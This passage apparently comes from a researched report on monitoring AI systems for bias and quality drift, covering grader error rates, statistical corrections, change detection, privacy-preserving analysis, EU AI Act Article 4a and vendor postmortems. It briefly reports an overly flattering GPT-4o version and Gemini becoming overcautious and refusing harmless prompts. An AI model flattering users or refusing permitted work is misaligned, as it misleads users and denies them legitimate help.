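For gender, this rate was below 0.1% on random chats for every model. It was much higher for some tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of chats.

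These figures are more reliable for some groups than for others. For gender, the ratings from the grader, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.86 with the average ratings of a varied group of people. The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The team concluded that graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people, but in its own results Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice GPT-4o's figure. This suggests choosing a grader separately for each kind of bias, though the samples were too small (50 pairs of answers for gender) to prove that Llama is the better grader. OpenAI has kept the name test, which has its own section in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

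A grader's agreement with people can be misleading when faults are rare. If one output in 10,000 is biased, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99.99% of the time. Developers also need to know the grader's recall, the share of real faults it catches.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated and human review of their company's chatbot, which takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality check reported no failures, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but it could score only three qualities, and none covered the contents of the order or its confirmation. It put 113 of the 114 notes about order contents or confirmation under "brand voice", and the pass/fail check didn't use its scores. Similarly, a grader that records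 only gender and skin tone would have nowhere to report that a system draws every old person as frail.

### The estimate of political bias in ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show political bias. It made this estimate by applying the grader from its fixed political test to a representative sample of production traffic.

OpenAI didn't publish the size of the sample, the grader's error rate, the share of responses that concerned politics or the score above which a response counted as biased. That threshold matters because even the company's own reference answers scored above zero. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no newer figure for live traffic.

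The missing share of political responses makes the result especially hard to interpret. If all the biased responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean any of the following:

| Share of responses about politics (hypothetical) | Rate of bias among those responses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Someone who uses ChatGPT to follow an election would care about the right-hand column. The total number of biased responses also matters, because 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

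A rate calculated over all images, including logos, landscapes and cats, is a poor measure of how a system draws doctors. Developers should report the rate among relevant outputs alongside the overall rate, and publish the number of outputs used to calculate each.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Rare faults also magnify the effect of grader errors. Suppose that 0.01% of outputs are biased, and that a grader has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which means it wrongly flags one unbiased output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the result is:

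| | Outputs | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 100 | 90 |
| Unbiased | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 |

The grader flags about 0.11% of outputs, eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of its flags are right.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from scientific peer reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly judged 3 of 94 other pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With those error rates and a true rate of 0.01%, only about one flag in 370 would be correct.

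OpenAI's political grader must have been much more accurate on ordinary traffic, or OpenAI must have limited or corrected its errors in some other way. If the grader had wrongly flagged 0.1% of responses, the raw total could not have been below 0.01%. Its false-alarm rate may have been tiny, because recipes and code are easy to recognise as non-political. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered the sample first, checked the flags by hand or corrected the total afterwards.

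A person should read at least a sample of the flagged outputs. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test for hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4, which looked like a serious decline. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations.

### Correcting the count

A developer that knows its grader's error rates can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for inaccurate medical tests:

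*true rate* = (*flagged rate* − *false-alarm rate*) / (*recall* − *false-alarm rate*)

In the example, this is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.09%, the estimate from the same flags would be that about 0.02% of outputs were biased. If it were 0.11%, the formula would give a negative number. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 400,000 unbiased outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Developers should publish this interval with the rate.

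A grader's error rates can also change when the model it grades changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI graders on exam answers from two models. With the same grader on biology questions, the denominator of the correction formula was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In the worst case, using one model's error rates to correct both scores made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A developer should therefore recheck its grader against human judgments after each update.

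Sampling more heavily where faults are likely also helps. If 1% of political answers are biased, 90% of the flags from the grader in the example will be correct on those answers, compared with 8% across all traffic. The developer can oversample political conversations, then weight the results by their share of traffic to estimate the overall rate. The developer still needs a smaller sample of everything else, because an answer about parenting or history can be politically slanted too.

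### What it means to find nothing

If people review a random sample and find no biased outputs, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the "rule of three", an upper limit with 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Zero cases in 30,000 outputs therefore supports a rate below 0.01%. At one minute per output, the review would take 500 hours.

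The rule assumes that reviewers catch every case and that the outputs are independent. If they catch only 90% of cases, the sample would have to grow to about 33,000. Ten answers from one conversation also provide less evidence than ten from different conversations. The choice of denominator matters too. If 1% of the 30,000 responses concern politics, the sample contains only 300 political answers, and finding no bias in them supports only the conclusion that the rate among political answers is below 1%.

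Getting no flags from a check is much weaker evidence than finding no faults. The check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing, missing all 23 defects. By the rule of three, its recall for such defects could be as high as 13%. The correction formula doesn't help, because a count of zero flags doesn't indicate how many faults the check missed.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

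Samples of this size include a lot of private material. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies usage without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model then removes any description that still contains private information.

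In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is good for finding what to test. If many users start asking for something new, developers can add it to the probe set. Anthropic also used Clio to find harmless requests that its safety filters wrongly flagged. But the minimum group size, which protects individuals, could also remove from the results a small language community whose members all get worse answers. The published results also exclude business customers.

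In its study of names, OpenAI protected privacy differently. It removed personal details from the prompts before GPT-4o analysed them, and it showed human raters only conversations from public datasets. As a result, nobody checked whether GPT-4o's ratings matched people's as closely on the private conversations. Removing personal details can also distort the labels. In its GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI suspected that this step was making some answers appear to contain invented facts.

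Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built an alternative based on differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. In the team's own test, it protected privacy better than a Clio-style system. However, the guarantee usually reduces the detail in the results, and patterns in small groups are the hardest to preserve.

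### Sensitive data under Article 4a

European data-protection law prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, such as data revealing a person's ethnic origin, religion or health, unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, allows some use of this data to find and correct bias. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the full text.

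Providers of high-risk systems may use such data if it is strictly necessary to meet the Act's requirements on bias in their datasets. Providers and deployers of other systems, which would include most image generators, may use it only for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article gives them permission but doesn't require them to look for bias. All of them must meet six conditions:

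- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
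- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

In a January 2026 joint opinion on the draft, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test and to limit the permission to sufficiently serious risks. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, but its wording on risk is looser than they requested, since almost any demographic skew could arguably harm fundamental rights.

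The conditions could also make good monitoring harder. A ban on access by other parties makes it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The duty to delete the data conflicts with the advice to keep old outputs so that a better grader can relabel them later.

Labelling a synthetic face probably doesn't fall under Article 4a at all. Special categories are a type of personal data, which must relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the Act's definition of biometric data has the same limit. A face generated from "a photo of a doctor" normally belongs to nobody. A developer could record its apparent skin tone without processing anyone's sensitive data. (Gender isn't a special category even for real people.)

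The answer may change if the user uploads a photograph, names a real person in the prompt or gets a picture that closely resembles someone in the training data. The prompt can also be sensitive, for example if a user mentions their religion while asking for a family portrait. Production traffic will contain such cases, but a developer can keep them out of a probe set. If a probe set is enough to detect the bias, the first condition rules out using real people's sensitive data to detect it.

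## Telling a real change from chance variation

Suppose the weekly figures for an image generator show that the share of women among the people pictured fell from 21% to 15%. The drop may be due to chance, because the figure varies even between runs of the same version. If chance is an unlikely explanation, three causes remain: users are asking for different things, the system has changed, or the grader now labels the same pictures differently.

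### Users, system or grader

A team can usually separate the causes by tracking production traffic, generating new images from its probe set, and having the current grader relabel a fixed set of old, human-labelled outputs.

| What changed | Production traffic | New images from the probe set | Old outputs, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Moves | Steady | Steady |
| The system | Moves | Moves | Steady |
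| The grader | Moves | Moves | Moves |

This can fail when a fault affects only requests that the probe set doesn't cover, because the result then looks like a change in users. Reweighting the traffic helps here. Suppose women make up 45% of the people in pictures of care jobs and 5% in pictures of technical jobs. If care jobs fall from 40% of requests to 25%, the overall share of women falls from 21% to 15% with no change in the system. To check for this, the team combines the new results with the old mix of requests:

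*reweighted share* = sum over all kinds of request of (*old share of requests* × *new share of women*)

In this example, the reweighted share is still 21%. If it had fallen to 15%, the team would suspect a change in the system or the grader. Reweighting corrects only for differences the team has recorded, and it can't account for a kind of request that didn't exist in the old period.

OpenAI split its traffic in a similar way to explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a general rise in the popularity of goblins was unlikely to be the cause. The split wasn't conclusive, because people who choose that personality may also ask about fantasy games more often. Stronger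 evidence came from training, where the reward for the Nerdy style favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

Changing the grader can shift scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading an essay grader to a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts studied.

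In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a fuller version of this check on ratings of chatbot answers and text summaries. The grader regularly rescored items from a fixed set with human labels, and a second monitor tracked the gap between its scores and those labels. Li then replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model. With 200 fixed items and one rescored for every five new outputs, the check detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

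Too few checks can also lead a team to blame the wrong thing. With the smaller set, Li's procedure wrongly reported a decline in the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers when the grader had become much harsher. The harsh scores set off the main alarm before the check on the grader had enough evidence. Li's remedy is to wait for a set period after the main alarm and attribute the change to the grader if the grader check also raises an alarm in that time. If the grader and the product have both changed, the procedure reports only the change in the grader, so the team must then examine the product again.

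Once a team knows the grader has changed, it needs to find out how the change affected the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the new scores only if they have all moved by a similar amount. If the ranking of outputs has changed, the team should rescore the old outputs. If the new grader no longer separates good outputs from bad, the team should withhold its scores.

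People's standards drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The study kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. Some voters may have started asking harder questions, and the records contain no prompt text to check this directly, but the rise persisted when the study controlled for language, difficulty and type of task.

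In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes didn't change, so voters still agreed about which answer was better. For a monitoring team, this is a reason to ask raters to compare new outputs with old ones rather than to judge whether an output is acceptable. When Chen and colleagues used other fixed models as a reference, the average monthly rise shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### How many images a comparison needs

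Two settings determine the sample size. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a change of a given size, often 80%. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of images needed in each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 21% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.293 / 0.0036, or about 640 images per period. Detecting a fall half as large, to 18%, would take about 2,700 images per period.

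The formula assumes that the images are independent, and images from the same prompt aren't. If a system always draws surgeons as men, twenty pictures of surgeons provide no more information about its overall balance than one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of images per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike those images are, from 0 for independent images to 1 for identical results. OpenAI's figures for gender in 4o image generation imply a *ρ* of at least about 0.25. With a *ρ* of 0.3 and 20 images per prompt, the design effect is 6.7. The 640 images carry about as much information as 96 independent ones, so the team needs roughly 4,300 images from 214 prompts.

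Running the same prompts in both periods avoids this penalty, because the differences between prompts cancel out. With a *ρ* of 0.3, about 450 images per period would be enough to detect the fall on those particular prompts. The team still needs many prompts to conclude that the system's images of doctors, bakers and tourists have changed in general. It will usually learn more from 200 prompts with five images each than from 50 prompts with twenty each.

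### The cost of many checks

A team usually tracks many measures. It might check five attributes for each of ten occupations, which makes 50 checks a week. If it tests each one at the 5% significance level, it can expect 2.5 false alarms a week when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, 92% of such weeks will have at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. Each check then uses a level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm in a week falls to at most 5%. But with 640 images per period, the chance of detecting the fall from 21% to 15% drops from 80% to about 31%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 1,390 images for each check.

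The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false. The team ranks its 50 results from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It compares the first *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, and so on up to 5%. It then raises an alarm for the last result that passes and every result ranked above it. The procedure suits an update that alters many measures at once. If only one measure has changed, it is hardly more sensitive than Bonferroni.

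A team can also repeat each check that raises an alarm, using new images for both periods. If it requires a second significant result, false alarms fall from 2.5 a week to about one every eight weeks. A real fall to 15% must then produce a significant result both times, so the chance of detecting it drops from 80% to 64%.

Combining all the measures into one reduces the number of checks but can hide a problem that affects only one of them. In one of Li's tests, quality fell on a single topic. When the drop was mild, the monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but the one that tracked each topic separately did.

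Checking a single measure repeatedly causes the same problem. According to Li, a common practice is to rerun an ordinary significance test every time a new result arrives. When Li did this on streams of scores from a grader that hadn't changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams for chatbot answers and 67% of those for summaries.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the results as often as it likes. Li allowed a total false-alarm chance of 10% across several measures, and false alarms occurred in 3% of the streams. The method was slow to detect small changes, taking a median of about 500 outputs to detect the lenient grader.

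### The cumulative-sum method

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, also allows continuous checking. It adds up evidence from one image to the next, so it can detect a small shift that no single week's sample would reveal.

To watch for a fall from 21% women to 15%, the team scores each picture by how much better the lower share explains it:

- a woman scores log(0.15 / 0.21) = −0.336;
- a man scores log(0.85 / 0.79) = +0.073.

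The running total *S* starts at zero, and each image updates it:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *score of image n*)

After two men, the total is 0.146. If a woman comes next, the total would fall to −0.190, so the method resets it to zero. Without the reset, the total could fall far below zero during a long normal period, which would delay a later alarm.

While women make up 21% of the pictures, each image lowers the total by 0.013 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. If their share falls to 15%, each image raises the total by about 0.0118 on average. With an alarm threshold of 9.2, the team would detect the shift after roughly 780 images (9.2 / 0.0118), which is in the fourth week at 200 images a week.

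The threshold comes from a classical result, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. A threshold of log *γ* guarantees an average of at least *γ* observations before a false alarm. The threshold here is log 10,000, or about 9.2, which guarantees an average of at least 10,000 images before a false alarm.

The guarantee is very cautious, because by a standard approximation the true average in this example is several hundred thousand images between false alarms. A team that simulated its own system could lower the threshold to about 5 and detect the shift after a little over 400 images, while still averaging more than 10,000 between false alarms.

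CUSUM works best for the shift it was designed to find. A fall to 10% would raise the alarm after about 290 images, but a fall to 19% might go unnoticed for a very long time, because the running total would still tend to drift downwards. Detecting a rise requires a second running total.

The method also depends on an accurate baseline. A share measured on 640 independent images has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the true share had been 18% all along, the total would hardly drift in either direction, and false alarms would occur about once every 3,400 images.

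### What breaks the guarantees

These figures assume that each result is independent of the ones before it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why real use violates that assumption. Users choose their next prompt after reading the last answer, and the model's later answers depend on the earlier conversation. The user population, the documents the system searches and the model itself can also change. After a change, the system may keep changing instead of settling at the new level that the simplest CUSUM calculation assumes.

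Even a fixed probe set can violate the assumption if the team runs similar prompts one after another. In the example, 126 men in a row are enough to reach the threshold of 9.2. If the list has seven consecutive occupations that the system almost always draws as male, at 20 images each, those 140 images could raise an alarm on every run. Shuffling the images helps, and so does comparing each prompt with its own baseline.

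Xie recommends modelling each result given earlier results, and re-establishing the original guarantees after an alarm. The article is a discussion piece that doesn't test these proposals, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that they would solve it.

Detectors can fail on long conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on dialogues in which performance began to decline at the first turn, which left no normal period to use as a baseline. For one measure, most settings couldn't keep false alarms to 5%, and the detectors for the other measures caught at most 11% of changes within 33 turns. A team can avoid this problem by starting each probe prompt in a new conversation, but it will then miss faults that appear only in long ones.

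### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the decline to three bugs in the machines and software that run its models.

| Fault | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Models | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
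| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

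The first bug affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. Misrouting was far rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

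The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude chooses each word at random from a list of likely candidates, and a fast method for finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared only some of the time, depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

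Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The first bug was also hard to detect while it affected few requests. On a test where Claude normally gets 80% of the questions right, a bug that misrouted 0.8% of them would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if every misrouted question failed. Detecting that drop would take about 62,000 questions per period, compared with fewer than 200 at the bug's peak of 16%.

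Those questions would have needed the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. Grouping the results by server would help more than adding questions, since a fault that affects 0.8% of all requests may affect every request on the wrong servers.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The complaints were also confusing, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

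The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported no ongoing issues on 12 September. According to the postmortem, a tiny share of requests on Google's cloud went to the wrong servers until 16 September.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex, a month later. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting more external tools to Codex, and more sessions were running long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which made the model less accurate. The decline users noticed therefore probably came from changes in both the system and how people used it.

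The Codex team dealt with the privacy problem by improving its feedback command so that engineers could trace a conversation that a user reported to the exact hardware that produced it. This works only for faults that users notice and report.

Claude Code had another decline in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the company explained them. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the product:

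- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic did not reproduce the problems at first, either in staff use or in its evaluations. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, had hidden the second fault from staff. The new line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. With enough evaluations, one such drop could easily occur by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how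 many it ran or how large they were. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

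## Deciding whether to act and choosing a correction

Once a team has ruled out chance and a faulty grader, it has to decide whether the problem warrants an update. Developers rarely publish their rules for this, so most of the evidence comes from public failures.

### What triggers an update

A developer may act because a measure has crossed a threshold, its testers judge the outputs unacceptable, or users complain. Press coverage can force a decision within days, and an authority can order a change. When a replacement model is already scheduled, the developer can include corrections in it that weren't urgent enough for their own update.

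Thresholds are the most predictable trigger for action, but researchers seldom set them. Smith and colleagues distinguish studies that only name an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women, from studies that also state how far a system may depart from it before it counts as failing. They list many of the first kind and only two clear examples of the second. Without a limit agreed in advance, a team under pressure to keep a popular product running can explain away almost any result.

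The limit also has to allow for chance. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared images from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with US workforce statistics. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the real share for only 8 of 43 occupations. The study used 50 images per occupation. With a sample that small, a system that showed women and men equally often for an evenly split occupation would still miss the five-point range nearly half the time. A team using that range as a pass mark would need about 385 images per occupation to reduce these false failures to 5%.

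Developers can act on complaints and press coverage without statistics, but these reports tend to be about faults that a single screenshot can prove. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) quote the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who described developers as "playing whack-a-mole and responding to what people draw the most attention to."

### Ranking findings

A team with several findings can compare them by severity, frequency, affected group and reversibility. Here are two invented ones:

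| | Finding A: 85% of doctors are men | Finding B: police officers appear beside Black teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Each picture is harmless; the harm comes from the total | A single picture can insult the person who asked for it |
| Frequency | 600,000 pictures of doctors a month | 300 pictures a month, or 2% of requests for Black teenagers |
| Affected group | Women, in one profession | Young people who already face suspicion |
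| Reversibility | Later pictures can restore the balance | Nobody can recall a picture once it is published |

Finding A involves 2,000 times as many pictures as finding B. If the team multiplied severity by frequency, A would come first unless one picture from B counted as at least 2,000 times as bad as one from A, and nobody can measure that ratio. It makes more sense for the team to use severity to decide how soon to act, and frequency to decide how much work to put into the correction. The team could deal with B the same day by instructing the system not to add police unless the user asks for them. A deserves more work but can wait a few weeks, because a rushed correction to 600,000 pictures could do more damage than the delay.

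The evidence needed also depends on how easily the correction can be reversed. A developer can delete a new instruction in minutes, so it can reasonably add one on weaker evidence than it would need before retraining a model.

### The available corrections

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, since they depend on the developer and on how much testing it does.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
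|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the feature | Hours | Every request for it | Users lose the good outputs too |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours to days | Every request that the language model processes | Unrelated outputs may change |
| Add attributes to users' prompts | Days | Requests that trigger the rule | It can override context or change the meaning |
| Change the filters | Days | Requests and outputs that the filters check | They may block harmless requests, and they can't supply missing variety |
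| Train the model further | Weeks | Every product that uses the model | Another bias may get worse |
| Change the training data and retrain | Months | Every product that uses the model | High cost, and possibly new skews |
| Roll back | Hours | Everything the update changed | Old faults return and improvements disappear |

Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault only if an update caused it, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. A rollback can't remove a bias that every earlier version shared.

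The choice of correction also depends on which part of the system produces the fault. In spring 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", and the language model that rewrites its prompts expanded this to "a diverse group". When they asked for "rich people", the language model added nothing about diversity. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, yet all 20 pictures showed a young man who appeared to be white. Removing stereotypes from the language model would not have helped with that last prompt, because the skew came from the image model.

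The correction that scores best on a test may also be too slow to use. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI scored six combinations of instructions and rewriting steps on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the improved ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step to the improved instructions raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

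Rewriting had side effects as well. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. An attempt to reduce one stereotype could also produce another. *DebiasPI* (2025) tested DALL·E 3 with prompts that listed races, or genders and races, to vary. In 93 of 200 cases, the model drew two panels showing a person before and after career success. In 14 of those, the two panels showed different skin tones, and the successful person always had the lighter skin.

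### DALL·E 2 in 2022

OpenAI gave a limited group access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and early users flagged biased images. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a correction for prompts that describe a person without naming a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI applied the correction at the system level and said the people shown would more accurately reflect the world's population.

OpenAI reported that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure measured users' impressions and doesn't show how closely the images matched the world's population or whether the added variety suited the prompts.

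OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. They asked for a person holding a sign and left the sign's wording unfinished, so that any words the system added to the prompt might appear on it. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got an image of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company added a race and gender to under-specified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

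Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, acknowledge that gender and race became more evenly distributed in the pictures, but object that OpenAI altered the user's words and left the model unchanged. The old skew can therefore return wherever the rewriting doesn't run. Naik and Nushi may have found such a case when they generated 50 portraits of "a person" through OpenAI's programming interface. About 70% of the people looked male, at least 70% looked white, and none looked East Asian. Roughly a fifth of the world's population is East Asian, so if OpenAI had been adding races in proportion to world population, the chance of getting no East Asian people in 50 pictures would have been about 1 in 70,000. The rewriting was probably inactive there or didn't apply to that prompt.

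The correction also covered only some kinds of bias. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that DALL·E now drew occupations with a range of skin tones and genders. But it still gave an African man a more worn-down house than an American man. When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed her listening to someone else, and the problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". The researchers chose these striking examples, so they can't show how common such pictures were.

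OpenAI also found that one of its own safety measures, removing violent and sexual images from the training data, had increased bias. It tested the effect by training two smaller models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the original data produced more images of men than of women, and the model trained on the filtered data produced images of almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves were biased.

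To repair this, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate how likely each remaining image was to come from the original data rather than the filtered data. It then gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed too often. For example, an image with a probability of 80% counted four times (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each, and the retrained model's pictures were much closer to those of the model trained on unfiltered data. But reweighting could only undo the filters' effect, not biases already in the original data, such as its favouring of male chief executives. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, which it says reduced the bias against generating women.

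### Gemini in 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and paused pictures of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, named two faults in a post on 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

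Raghavan defended the original aim, arguing that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. He also wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. He didn't explain whether the tuning had changed the image model or the instructions around it, so outsiders can't tell which kind of correction failed. The pause was a blunt measure, but it stopped both faults before Google had repaired either.

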